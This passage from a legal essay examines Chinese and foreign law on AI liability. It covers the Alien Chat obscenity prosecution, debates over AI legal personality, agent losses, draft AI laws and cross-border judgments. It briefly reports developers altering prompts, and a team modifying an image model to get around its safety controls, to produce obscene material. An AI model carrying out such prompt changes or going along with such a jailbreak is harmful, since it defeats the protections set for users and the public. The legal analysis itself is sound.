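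Two developers in Shanghai launched Alien Chat, an "emotional companionship" app, in 2023. It relied on an overseas AI model, according to Cao's *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (2026). Police detained the developers in April 2024 after explicit content turned up in the chat histories. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). HaystackID's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* reports that paying users spent more than 3.63 million yuan. The Xuhui District People's Court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to a year and a half for producing pornographic material for profit.

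Although neither developer had written the conversations, the court found intent in their earlier changes to the prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model to shape its replies to every user. The OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026) summarises the ruling as finding that they deliberately changed the prompts so that the app would generate obscene content they could make money from.

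Under the Criminal Law, people act intentionally if they know that their conduct will have a harmful result and want or accept that result. They do not need to know every detail. A publisher who commissions a hundred pornographic stories acts intentionally before reading any of them. In the court's view, the developers had done something similar with a machine, so it did not have to attribute any state of mind to the model.

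ComplexDiscovery fairly describes the ruling as a shift from AI autonomy to human intent, but the link between the prompts and the conversations needs more support than that description suggests. Users typed their own messages, and another company had trained the model. If the model would have generated the same text without the developers' changes, those changes did little to produce it. Experts could test this by running the same conversations with and without the changed prompts, much as the Beijing judges altered Li's settings in court to see whether the picture changed. The wording of the prompts also matters, because an instruction to make characters livelier is weak evidence of intent to produce pornography, while an instruction to ignore restrictions on sexual content is strong evidence.

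The developers appealed, and the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court opened the hearing on 14 January 2026. The court soon adjourned so that experts could give opinions on the technology, according to a defence lawyer quoted in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026). MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) reports that the judges were considering whether to appoint recognised experts. The convictions cannot take effect until the appeal court rules, and its ruling may depend on the technical evidence.

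The outcome will matter most for companies whose intent is less clear. A developer that installs filters, which a few users bypass, does not intend the explicit chats that result. A company that notices explicit chats in its logs but keeps charging for them and doesn't change its prompts is harder to judge, because prosecutors could argue that it accepted them. The Xuhui court did not have to decide such a case because it found a deliberate change to the prompts.

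A court in Zhejiang province had an easier case, reported in September 2026. Zheng, a former game company programmer, and his team had modified an image and video model to get around its safety controls. According to the OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI to Produce and Sell* (2026), the system generated hundreds of thousands of obscene images, and the court sentenced six people for producing and distributing them. The defendants had made and sold the material themselves, so they could not blame customers' prompts.

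### Could a robot be the offender?

In all these cases the prosecutors could find a person with intent. Liu Xianquan, a criminal law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, became the best-known Chinese advocate of preparing for cases where they cannot find one. *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, a Japanese translation of one of his articles, divides the technology's development into a past of ordinary robots, a present of weak AI and a future of strong AI.

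Liu Xianquan treats machines in the first two periods as tools, so responsibility lies with the people who design or use them. The same is true in the future period if a robot acts within its programming, because it is carrying out its designer's will. But he thinks a strong AI system could also act outside its programming, on a will of its own. Chinese criminal law excuses people who, because of mental illness, cannot recognise or control what they are doing. He argues that a robot that could recognise and control its actions would meet the conditions for responsibility, and that an offender need not be human, since companies can already be offenders. He proposes punishments suited to robots, such as deleting their data, modifying their programs or destroying them permanently.

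Ye Liangfang of Zhejiang University replies in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* that no such machine is possible if intelligence includes a mind and not just algorithms. Ye gives three reasons. AI performs well only within single fields and cannot move between them. It cannot develop consciousness by itself or receive it from outside, so it cannot have free will. And because it has no human emotions, it cannot enjoy a crime or suffer from a punishment.

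The claim about single fields is out of date, since one general-purpose model now writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions. The claim about consciousness is a prediction that nobody can yet check, and criminal responsibility may not require consciousness. The German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf argues that courts do not establish free will in human defendants either. They ask whether the accused acted intentionally, could know that the act was wrong and had no excuse, and he thinks the law could extend those concepts to autonomous machines. Jan Joerden, also German, disagrees. He thinks that responsibility and guilt mean nothing without freedom, and that the freedom the law attributes to people does not extend to robots.

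Ye's point about punishment is the most persuasive. A company cannot feel a fine, but its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, so they have reason to behave differently. Punishing a robot affects nobody in this way unless losing it hurts its owner, and then the owner is the one being punished. A robot that could anticipate and avoid deletion might be deterred in some sense, but a developer who could build in that response could more simply build in the rule against the crime.

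The proposed punishments also look very much like safety measures. The draft traffic law would let the authorities stop the use of a dangerous driving system and recall the cars without charging the software with a crime. Holding a trial before modifying a program would add condemnation, but it would take longer and might draw attention away from whoever released the system. Liu Xianquan does not excuse humans who were also at fault, but a company facing prosecution would have an obvious interest in blaming the robot.

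In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019), Liu Yanhong, also a criminal law scholar, objects to the whole discussion. She traces a surge of Chinese writing on criminal law and AI to 2017, when the State Council published its national AI plan, and thinks much of it invents false problems. She argues that scholars have arbitrarily joined "AI" to legal concepts and mistaken questions about applying existing law for fundamental ones. Later cases mostly support her. Courts applied ordinary offences to people even in seemingly novel cases, such as drunk driving with driver assistance on and obscene chatbots. Her objection does not rule out the future case, and supporters of the debate answer that the risk is worth considering before it arises.

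The cases also expose a difficulty with Liu Xianquan's distinction. "Outside its programming" makes sense for a robot that follows written instructions and then does something else. But a language model's replies come from patterns in its training data and nobody writes them individually, so all of them or none could count as outside the program. The developers of Alien Chat had not programmed any of the conversations for which the court convicted them. Their instructions, knowledge and profit connected them to the text, and a court can look for those without deciding where the programming ends.

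Yu Chong's *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* starts from the view that criminal law should assess the conduct of the people who develop AI, not the "conduct" of the AI, and look for the human fault behind a faulty algorithm. Yu would also have companies explain how their algorithms reach decisions and keep their data transparent, so that criminal law can help prevent disasters instead of only responding to them.

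Negligence is the hardest case for this approach. If an automated car kills someone although its engineers followed every standard and could not have foreseen the failure, no human has committed a crime. Prosecutors could respond by demanding more and more foresight from engineers, but they would then be punishing people for taking part in a useful activity that sometimes goes wrong. Convicting the car would assign guilt without giving the victim's family the compensation and explanation they need, which depend on insurance, product liability and access to the vehicle's data.

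## Should AI have legal status? The Chinese scholarly debate

If an automated car kills someone and no engineer was careless, punishing the car does nothing for the victim's family. Some Chinese civil lawyers think giving an AI system civil status might help the family, because a civil subject can own money as well as owe it. They would let the system hold a fund or an insurance policy and pay compensation out of it.

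Scholars who favour a limited legal status for AI start from companies, which the Civil Code treats as persons although they have no body or mind. They infer that legal personality (the status of being able to hold rights and duties) is a technique that the legislature can extend wherever it is useful. They also argue that autonomous systems will cause losses that no developer, provider or user could have foreseen, and that fault liability leaves those losses with the victim. A limited status, they say, would let victims be compensated from the system's own money without giving AI the same status as human beings.

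Yuan Zeng's 2017 version of the argument became a standard reference. According to Sun Zhanli's 2018 survey of the early debate, *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, Yuan thought AI could act independently and so qualified for rights and duties. Yuan argued that its legal personality should be limited, however, because its ability to bear the consequences was limited. Yuan also wanted compulsory liability insurance, human-centred supervision and a dedicated AI statute.

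### Companies and what stands behind them

Guo Shaofei (2018) makes the broadest case for legal status in *“电子人”法律主体论*, proposing a new legal subject called the "electronic person". It would cover machines and software that show human-like intelligence and some autonomy, but not cash machines or automated share-trading programs, which only follow fixed steps. Guo argues that the law has repeatedly changed which humans, animals and lifeless things it counts as persons, and so can add another kind.

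Guo also relies on official practice, but the evidence is thin. In 2010 Paro, a Japanese robot seal that keeps elderly people company, received an entry in a household register, with its inventor as its father. In 2016 the American road-safety agency told Google that a self-driving system could count as a "driver" under federal law, but its letter only interpreted vehicle safety standards and gave the software no rights or debts. In 2017 Saudi Arabia made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen. Liu Yanhong, the critic of AI legal scholarship, dismisses this as a publicity stunt by a country where women could not yet drive.

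None of these examples is Chinese, but Guo presents the electronic person as a response to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which calls for clarifying "人工智能法律主体". The phrase can mean either AI as a legal subject or the legal subjects responsible for AI. The second meaning seems more likely because the phrase appears in a sentence about tracing and accountability.

Liu Yanhong objects to the comparison with companies because a company's will always comes from people, such as managers who take a decision together. Recognising companies as legal persons therefore does not justify recognising a machine that is supposed to have a will of its own. A defender of legal status for AI could point to foundations, which are legal persons in China even though they have no members, only assets and a purpose. But a foundation acts through a council of people, whom a court or regulator can hold to account.

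Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018), in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格*, partly address this. They start from the priority of human rights and would give AI legal personality by fiction, with a registration system borrowed from company law. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* (2024), a later defence of the fiction, adds a human supervisor and rules on the system's property and on ending its existence. The arrangement is workable, but it weakens the argument for personality, because the more closely a human supervisor controls the system, the less reason there is to treat the system as the one that acted.

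### Whether status needs a mind

Yuan Zeng returned to the subject in *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* (2020) and put more weight on function. He argues that the law has always granted legal personality to solve practical problems, as it did with companies, so nobody has to show that an AI system thinks or feels before the law can grant it personality.

Several scholars disagree. Sun Zhanli considers autonomous awareness and the ability to express a will necessary for legal personhood, and expects the law to treat AI first as a tool and perhaps, much later, as a person by fiction. Yang and Fanaei (2023), in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law*, observe that robots lack the biological elements of real personhood. However, companies are legal persons although they have neither biological elements nor awareness, so neither can be decisive.

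Yuan is right about that, but his position means that the case for status rests entirely on practical grounds. Shi Guanbin (2019) openly accepts this in *人工智能民事主体资格论*. Shi finds no objection in principle to giving AI legal status and does not think it would degrade human beings. For Shi, the question is whether it would serve human interests better than the alternatives, and Shi saw no urgency because existing law could still handle the problems.

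Song Jianbao, who directs research on internet justice at the China Institute of Applied Law, uses the same history to argue against legal status for AI. In an article for the court newspaper, Song notes that slaves and other dependants gained legal capacity as economic relations changed, not because they became more intelligent. Companies gained it because businesses had become too large or long-lasting for one person to run. Song therefore considers AI's level of intelligence irrelevant, and thinks its social role does not yet justify the legal machinery that status would require.

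The argument that intelligence has never been the test for legal status is a good answer to scholars who base their case for AI's status on the technology. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024), one of the post-ChatGPT arguments for status, cites the models' power to think and understand, and the growth of their parameters towards the scale of the human brain. If intelligence has never been the test, a better model does not strengthen the case.

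Liu Yanhong raises the more practical difficulty of deciding which of the countless kinds of robots and programs would qualify. She also asks whether developers could still own a system and whether they would need its consent to change its code. Language models make the problem harder, because one model may serve a million customers at once and the provider can replace it overnight. The law could instead register the service, whichever model runs it, and attach the fund to that. But the registered person would then be a line of business, which the provider can already set up as a company.

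### Losses that nobody could foresee

The American lawyer John Frank Weaver argues for legal status as a last resort. *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (2019), the Chinese translation of a chapter of his book, distinguishes AI used for convenience from AI that improves people's work. Weaver argues that people have a duty to supervise only the second kind, such as a surgical system. He would make the AI system itself liable if the supervisor was not at fault, nobody else caused the accident and the product had no defect. Insurance or a reserve fund would then pay the victim.

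Few accidents so far fit that description. Chinese articles often open with the robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015. Liu Yanhong argues that it was an ordinary machine whose automatic program had been triggered, and that legally the death resembled any other industrial accident. Her argument is less convincing if it extends to today's AI systems, which choose their own steps and do things nobody programmed them to do.

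However, the law has long dealt with unpredictable behaviour by animals without making them civil subjects. If a dog bites without warning, its keeper is liable under Article 1245 of the Civil Code even if the keeper was careful, unless the injured person caused the harm deliberately or through gross negligence. One of the American proposals in Sun's survey would likewise treat autonomous robots as the law treats children or animals, with duties for the people who use them.

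The gap therefore results from a choice about who bears a loss, which the Supreme People's Court made when it confirmed fault-based liability as the default. Anyone who finds this too hard on victims can argue for strict liability on providers. Giving AI legal status could also soften the rule, but less directly.

Wu Handong, a leading scholar of intellectual property, wrote in 2017 that a robot under the control of civil subjects does not qualify for independent status. Sun infers that a robot outside anyone's control might. The legal scholar Hao Tiechuan thinks AI will not escape human control, and compares it to the Monkey King of Chinese legend, with humanity as the Buddha who can always subdue him.

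Loss of control would be a strange reason to grant AI legal status, because people would be least willing to let a system that nobody could stop own property and make contracts. Liu Yanhong adds that a machine cleverer than its makers would have no reason to accept the status that today's lawyers had designed for it. Wang Liming, one of the most influential scholars of the Civil Code, was more cautious in 2018. He thought AI had not yet upset the traditional theory of civil subjects, and that the law should keep to that theory for the time being.

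### What the robot's own money would do

Yuan's compulsory insurance and Shi's similar scheme are meant to give legal status practical effect. Shi compares the insured sum to a company's registered capital, the amount its shareholders commit to it. The comparison is slightly inexact, because a robot would need a minimum amount of insurance, while China abolished the minimum capital requirement for most companies in 2014.

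The most common objection to legal personality for AI is that people would still provide the money for compensation. Liu Yanhong argues that a payment from insurance or a fund is the liability of whoever paid into it, and the legal scholar Zheng Ge calls legal personality unnecessary for the same reason. That does not settle the question, because a company's money also comes from people at first, yet its debts are its own. An AI system that earned fees and kept them would be in a similar position.

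A better objection is that legal status could leave victims worse off when the fund runs out. Compulsory insurance works without any new legal person. When a Chinese driver injures somebody, the compulsory policy pays up to its limit and the driver or owner owes the rest. If the car were the debtor, the policy would pay the same amount, but whoever owed the rest might have no money to pay it. For the victim, the main effect of legal status would be to cap what the people behind the machine have to pay.

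Some supporters, such as Guo, want to narrow the liability of those behind the electronic person to encourage AI development. But a developer can already limit its liability by putting a risky service into a subsidiary, which has to keep accounts and name a human legal representative. If the subsidiary has only one shareholder, that shareholder must prove that its assets are separate from the subsidiary's or share the subsidiary's debts. A robot with a fund would also limit the developer's liability, but with fewer of these protections unless the legislature copied them all.

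In his 2020 article, Yuan seems to recognise the danger, since he makes "piercing the AI veil" the first rule for deciding who is responsible. In company law, piercing the veil means holding shareholders liable for the company's obligations, and courts do it only exceptionally, mostly for abuse. As a first rule it would protect victims well, but it would also remove most of the reason for giving AI separate legal status.

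### Between person and thing

Many Chinese scholars look for a position between treating AI as a person and treating it as a thing. Yang Lixin, a civil-law professor at Renmin University, proposed in 2018 that intelligent robots have an "artificial quasi-personality". It resembles human personality because people made the robot to resemble them, but the robot remains a thing, and if it hurts someone, the rules on defective products apply. The victim can therefore still claim against a manufacturer with money, and the quasi-personality does not affect who pays. Low, Wan and Wu (2022), in *The Future of Machines*, describe the usual view that one can be either a subject or an object of the law but not both. On that view, Yang's robot is an object despite its quasi-personality.

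Another compromise is to treat AI as a legal subject only in certain situations. *论机器人的法律人格* (2018) treats AI as an object in principle but lets the law use a legal fiction of personhood where it is needed. For contracts, *人工智能自主交易行为的私法规制* (2024), an article on AI that trades by itself, would recognise an "electronic legal person" able to declare its own intentions within a particular field. Contracts it made outside that field would not take effect until a human legal representative approved them.

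The Civil Code already requires approval for many contracts made by children over eight. The 2024 article that argues from the models' intelligence extends this comparison and proposes making AI a person of limited capacity with a guardian.

Song Jianbao reaches a similar result while denying AI any legal status. If an AI system makes and performs a contract entirely by itself, Song would treat it as the party's agent and apply agency law. The Hangzhou Internet Court refused to do this in Liang's case because an agent must be a civil subject, so Song's solution requires either changing the statute or applying agency law by analogy. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo (2018) argues that scholars and policymakers often confuse legal agency with legal personhood. He would consider legal agency for robots but rules out full personhood for the foreseeable future.

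The closest European model comes from the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner. He would give software agents only the legal capacity they need to conclude contracts for others, and no assets of their own. If an agent acted wrongfully, the person or company using it would be liable even if they had been careful, much as an employer is liable for staff.

Supporters of a separate fund often draw on an older model from Roman law. A slave was not a legal person but could trade for the master, who often set aside a sum called the *peculium* for this purpose. People who dealt with the slave could normally recover up to the value of that sum. But if the master had appointed the slave to run a business, its customers could claim the whole debt from the master. A company that offers its AI agent to the public looks much more like a master who did this.

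### One loss and a fund that is too small

Suppose Mei, who owns a shop, pays a provider for an AI agent that finds suppliers and buys stock. She entrusts it with 500,000 yuan, and it sends the whole sum to a fraudster with a convincing website. The money can't be recovered. The agent has a fund or insurance policy worth 200,000 yuan, so someone has to bear the remaining loss of 300,000 yuan.

| Approach | Who bears the missing 300,000 yuan |
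|---|---|
| Fault liability, as in current law | The provider if it was at fault, otherwise Mei |
| AI as a company-like person with its own assets | Mei, unless she can also claim against the provider |
| Limited personality with a general rule of piercing the veil | The provider |
| AI as a person of limited capacity | The guardian |
| Teubner's partial capacity | Whoever used the agent to perform the contract, probably the provider, if the agent acted wrongfully |
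| Roman *peculium* | Mei, unless the provider put the agent in charge of the business |

Under current law, Mei would recover either all of her loss beyond the insurance or none of it. A paid representative under a Chinese service contract of this kind owes compensation for losses caused by its fault, so she would have to prove carelessness even if she sued in contract. Her case would be good if the provider had let the agent send 500,000 yuan to a new supplier without asking her, but weak if the provider had required confirmation and she had clicked "yes".

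The company-like version is the worst for Mei. The 2024 article on autonomous trading would make an AI system with independent property liable in principle. Its other sanctions are correcting the program, deleting data and compulsory destruction, none of which would pay for Mei's stock. She would have to show that the provider was liable too, for instance because it had given the agent a fund far too small for the sums it handled. That is nearly the same fault claim she would have had if the AI were not a legal person.

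Guardianship looks much better at first, but it is hard to say who the guardian should be. Under Article 1188 of the Civil Code, when a child who has property injures someone, the compensation comes out of that property and the guardian pays the rest. By analogy, the fund would pay 200,000 yuan and the guardian 300,000. If the provider is the guardian, the rule amounts to strict liability. If the guardian is the user, who gives the agent its daily instructions, Mei would owe the 300,000 yuan to herself.

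Song's agency rule has the same weakness. Article 164 makes an agent liable to its principal for bad work, but here the agent would be a program with no legal status or assets. Agency law is more useful for deciding whether Mei is bound to an honest supplier than for deciding who repays her.

In every version that protects Mei, the money comes from a person or company that already exists.

### What the scholars' draft laws leave out

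China has no general AI law, but two groups of scholars have each drafted one. Neither draft has official force, and neither makes AI itself liable in its provisions on liability.

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the earlier draft, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Article 71 defines developers, providers and users as individuals or organisations, so an AI system cannot be any of them. Under Article 66, a developer or provider that has failed in its duties under the law must pay compensation when AI harms someone's personal rights, unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Another article requires that humans be able to supervise and control AI continuously.

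Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, propose more detailed liability rules. A provider that neglects its duties under the law would be liable for the resulting harm. For "critical" AI, the provider would have to prove it was not at fault, and other statutes may cap the compensation unless there was intent or gross negligence. Users would be liable for their own fault. People who know of a serious safety risk and do nothing could owe punitive damages.

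This draft also provides for insurance, but without giving AI legal personality. Article 26 encourages developers and providers to insure their AI but does not compel them. Under Article 91, an injured person can claim directly from the insurer, and whoever committed the tort must cover any shortfall. If the provider was liable, Mei would therefore receive 200,000 yuan from the insurer and 300,000 from the provider. If the provider had met all its duties, no one would owe her the rest under Article 91. In that case the draft does less for her than Weaver's scheme, though the shift in the burden of proof makes such cases rarer for critical AI.

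The drafters included Zheng Zhifeng, who translated Weaver's argument for AI liability into Chinese; Xu Xiaoben, who suggested treating AI as an author by legal fiction; and Han Xuzhi, who published a critique of the whole idea of AI as a legal subject in 2019. Despite their different interests, they agreed on a chapter that assigns liability only to people and organisations. They may simply have wanted a draft the legislature could use, but their agreement suggests that the practical rules depend little on the theoretical dispute.

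Other questions remain unsettled. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024), a forum with members of both groups, was published with an editor's note stating that the aims, structure and detailed rules of an AI law were still in serious dispute. By then the Academy's model law had reached version 2.0.

### AI agents and the return of the question

Novelli, Floridi and Sartor find that, in the international debate, optimism about technology broadens discussion of rights, while scepticism narrows it. The Chinese literature fits this pattern reasonably well. Articles on AI personality multiplied after AlphaGo's victories at Go and the State Council's 2017 plan. Liu Yanhong's attack followed in 2019, and chatbots had prompted new proposals by 2024.

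Guo imagined a care robot that notices supplies are running low and orders more, at a price the patient thinks too high. If the robot is an object, Guo wrote, the patient bears all the consequences and will trust such machines less. If it is an electronic person, the law can treat it as the patient's agent, and costs fall. Purchases through AI agents have since become ordinary. By February 2026, for example, people were ordering milk tea through Qwen.

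The example now looks weaker, because under agency law the patient would still have to pay if the seller had good reason to think the robot was authorised, as an online shop almost always would. Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law leads to much the same result without classifying the robot. The patient's complaint should really be against the company that let the robot spend so freely.

Official policy in 2026 treated AI agents' growing independence as a reason for clearer authorisation and better records. Neither the May policy on agents nor the Supreme People's Court's Opinions in September depended on whether AI has legal personality.

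Some academic discussion has moved in the same direction. *中国人工智能立法* (June 2026), an essay on how to design China's AI law, traces many of the risks to a mismatch between *neng*, the ability to do things, and *zhi*, roughly the intelligence to do them well. The essay treats legislation as a way to fit both to the task. An agent that can empty a bank account but cannot recognise a fake supplier is an example of this mismatch. The remedy would be to restrict what the agent may do, because giving it a legal identity would not improve its judgement.

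Pressure to give AI legal status could still grow. If agents hire other agents across several companies and countries, it may become very hard to identify the person the law should hold responsible for a loss. Giving each agent a registration number would help, and supporters of legal status would probably see it as a first step. But the number need only work like a car's number plate, which identifies the owner without making the car a person.

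### The European idea and the American bans

Chinese supporters of legal status for AI often cite a resolution on robots that the European Parliament passed on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123. In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, when it assessed future legislation, a specific legal status for robots in the long run. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Guo reports the wording accurately, but this was one option on a list for study, so it is weak evidence that Europe was inclined to grant status.

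In 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against the idea, partly because, as Liu Yanhong also argues, a company has human beings who represent and direct it. A group of experts advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons could and should answer for the harm. They added that giving a robot its own fund would in effect cap liability, and predicted that victims would then try to pierce the "electronic veil". Yuan Zeng's 2020 article adopts piercing the veil as its leading rule, though the European group had seen it as a reason not to grant legal personality.

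The European Parliament changed course in October 2020. Its proposal for a liability regime stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience and that their only task is to serve humanity. The EU's later legislation on AI and on defective products likewise places duties on companies and other persons the law already recognizes.

Some legislators in the United States want to rule out AI personhood before anyone grants it. Idaho did so in 2022 with a law that also denies personhood to animals and features of the environment, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, barring them from marrying or owning property, and leaving responsibility with the humans and companies involved.

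China has less need for such bans, since a judge cannot add to the Civil Code's list of civil subjects, though neither a ban nor a closed list determines who must repay Mei. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under American law someone could set up a limited liability company, put an AI system in charge through its operating agreement, and then withdraw, leaving a legal person with no human members. A Chinese company must have a legal representative drawn from its directors or managers, so an AI system could hardly be left openly in sole charge of one.

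### Legal status and moral concern

Philosophers distinguish beings that can do right or wrong from beings whose interests matter morally, but neither category determines legal status. A company can own land and be sued, though nobody thinks it can suffer. Animals can suffer, but the Civil Code treats them as property. A newborn can do no wrong but has full capacity for rights.

Most of the Chinese debate on civil status concerns money and blame. Guo also brings in ethics, arguing that AI is becoming able to make moral decisions, such as whom an automated car should protect, and that moral and legal status have a common root. This argument concerns what AI can be held responsible for and leaves open whether anything can be bad for the AI itself.

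In *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, Luo Ao and Li Tao describe AI as developing from a moral tool to a partner and then to something close to a moral subject, because it increasingly shapes how people see and act. They conclude that people should build ethical principles into the technology and govern it together to keep AI safe and controllable, and they do not list protecting AI as an aim.

In *被害者視角：刑法何以保護人工智能體？* (2021), a paper from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Jia Jian asks whether criminal law should protect AI agents as victims. The paper draws on the growth of legal protection for animals and nature. It cites an Illinois statute that requires owners to feed and shelter their animals and forbids cruelty, and a 1979 case in which the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, appeared as a plaintiff. The judge gave the state two years to end grazing on the mountain where the bird lived.

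These examples support protecting AI systems better than they support giving them legal status. The Illinois statute regulates how people treat animals without letting animals own anything, and conservation groups sued alongside the palila. If an AI system had interests that mattered, the law could protect them in the same way, or as it protects the names and likenesses of the dead. Whether it has such interests is a separate question. Liu Yanhong argues that a robot feels less than an ant, since any pain it showed would be its designer's work. The fact that a robot was designed does not quite prove that it feels no pain, but she is right that nobody has shown that it does.

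Legal status without moral concern could even leave an AI system worse protected. Under the 2024 proposal for electronic legal persons, the AI would owe the debt and could be compulsorily destroyed for failing its customers. If the answer to Jia's question were ever yes, that sanction would be the first part of the proposal to need rewriting.

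## What these rules mean for agreements between states

China, the United States and the European Union do not treat AI systems as legal persons, so only the people and companies behind a system can be defendants when something goes wrong. This common ground could help governments agree on rules for AI.

A treaty binds states, which carry it out by imposing duties on people and organisations under their own laws. If every country's law holds a developer, provider or user responsible for an AI system, states can negotiate over what those parties must do, such as testing systems, keeping records or paying for harm. A country that let an AI system be liable for its own debts would undermine such a treaty, because companies could move there, give each system a small fund and leave victims to claim only from that fund.

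The Montreal Convention of 1999, which China and the United States have both joined, is an example of how this can work. Under it, an airline pays for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight. Up to a fixed sum, the claimant does not have to prove fault. Above that sum, the airline avoids liability only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else alone was to blame. The United Nations model law on automated contracting does something similar on a small scale by attributing a program's actions to whoever used it.

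But the airline treaty also fixes the standard of liability and lists the courts that can hear a claim, and states have not agreed on either for AI. Even if states agree on who can be liable, that party may not be held liable. Under Chinese law, Liang could sue a company over the chatbot's promise, but the company owed him nothing. China starts from fault, the EU now applies product liability to software, and American courts mostly decide case by case under state law. Zhao notes that these differences matter to companies assessing their liability across borders.

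Getting evidence across borders is also difficult. American litigants can demand a company's internal documents before trial, and Chinese courts can order a developer to produce training records. However, Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court without official approval. A film studio suing a Chinese video generator in Los Angeles might win an order for the training records and still not receive them, because the company would face an American penalty for withholding them and a Chinese penalty for handing them over without approval.

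Governments also gave up nothing to reach this common ground, because no major government was trying to make AI a legal person. But the question is still discussed in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America reports in DigiChina's *Forum* that it came up in sessions at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, including whether AI agents should bear liability.

### A picture copied in another country

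If an American company printed Li's portrait of a young woman at dusk on posters and sold them in Ohio, the Beijing Internet Court's 2023 judgment protecting the picture would be of little use to Li. Copyright is territorial, so Chinese copyright does not cover copies made and sold in Ohio, and Li would need an American copyright.

The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets Li seek protection for his picture in the United States. The convention's members, including China and the United States, must give authors from other member countries the rights they give their own, a rule called national treatment. Protection abroad does not depend on protection at home, and the law of the country where the author seeks protection determines its extent. The convention does not settle whether someone who prompts and adjusts an image generator is an author. Li would therefore get what an American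 with the same picture would get, which is very little if the court shares the U.S. Copyright Office's view of prompts.

Li could probably sue in an American federal court without first applying for registration, because that requirement covers only American works. American courts have disagreed about whether posting a picture online publishes it everywhere at once, which could complicate this. The Copyright Office's opinion would not bind the judge. Without timely registration, Li could not claim statutory damages or legal fees. He would have to prove his own loss or the company's profit from the posters, and few people would do that over one generated picture.

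National treatment can also give foreigners more protection than they would get at home. If a shop in Shenzhen sold copies of Jason Allen's prize-winning Midjourney picture, Allen could sue there under Chinese law. His 624 prompts, which the US Copyright Office did not accept as authorship of the image, might be his best evidence if he saved them. He could then have rights in China over an image that the Office regards as free for anyone to use in the United States.

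If the American company also put Li's portrait on its website, Li might sue in China, because Chinese rules let claimants sue where they found the online copy if the infringer is abroad. But a company with no property in China could ignore the judgment unless an American court enforced it. In a 2007 case about a French judgment on fashion photographs posted online, a federal appeal court in New York held that American judges should first check whether French law gave publishers protection comparable to American free-speech law. They would apply the same check to a Chinese judgment. Chinese courts are also cautious about recognising foreign judgments, and the Supreme People's Court's 2021 guidance on doing so does not cover intellectual property cases.

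The Berne Convention has worked since 1886 despite these differences. Under it, countries can have different ideas of authorship as long as they do not discriminate against foreigners. The same approach would suit AI output, but Li would get equal treatment in each country, not necessarily the same result.

### A false statement in two countries

False statements are harder to deal with, because the countries disagree about how far the law should restrict speech. Suppose a Chinese company's chatbot tells users in Shanghai and California that Gao, a Shanghai engineer with clients in both places, went to prison for fraud. She has never had a criminal case, but one client in each place believes the chatbot and drops her.

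In a Chinese court, the law of the victim's habitual residence governs online harm to reputation, so Chinese law would apply. Gao would have to prove that the statement was about her, that it was false and lowered her standing, and that the company was at fault. The simplest way to prove fault would be to show that the company ignored a notice from her. Like the lawyer who sued Baidu, she could get an apology without proving financial loss, but she would need evidence to get compensation for the lost client.

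In California, Gao would first have to show that the company had enough connection with the state for its courts to hear the case. She would then have to prove that a reader took the false statement as fact and that the company had been careless. California has no equivalent of the Chinese notice rule, but if the company ignored her complaint, that would be good evidence that it was careless from then on. The company would cite its warnings, as OpenAI did when the radio host Mark Walters sued it. Gao would have a stronger case than Walters, because her client believed the answer and left.

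If Gao were a public figure, American law would also require proof that the company knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. That test was designed for newspapers and is hard to apply to a company whose staff never saw the statement. Chinese law has no such rule for public figures, though Article 1025 of the Civil Code protects reporting in the public interest.

If Gao wins in California but the company keeps its money in Hangzhou, she may need a Chinese court to recognise the judgment. China and the United States have no treaty on recognising each other's judgments, but a Chinese court can recognise one on the basis of reciprocity, meaning that American courts would do the same for a Chinese judgment. In 2017 a court in Wuhan recognised a California judgment on this basis, noting that an American court had earlier enforced a Chinese judgment over a helicopter accident. Under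 the 2021 guidance, Chinese judges may refuse to enforce any damages that clearly exceed the actual loss. They can also refuse recognition if a Chinese court has already decided the same dispute, so Gao's case in Shanghai could block recognition of her California judgment.

Suppose Gao wins in Shanghai and the company's money is in California. Under the SPEECH Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect American writers from foreign defamation judgments, an American court may not recognise such a judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. Gao would almost certainly have to rely on the second condition and in effect prove her case again. If she failed, she would normally have to pay the company's legal fees. American courts would be even less likely to enforce an order to apologise, because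 American recognition statutes mainly cover money judgments.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, a general treaty on recognising judgments, would not help Gao or Li even if both countries joined it, because it excludes defamation and intellectual property. Governments can write a recognition rule into a more specialised treaty. The 1992 convention on oil pollution makes the shipowner liable, requires insurance on larger tankers and obliges members to recognise each other's judgments. China has joined it, while the United States relies on its own statute. A treaty on physical damage by AI could copy that model, but a treaty on false statements would conflict with American free-speech law.

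### What Chinese officials mean by control

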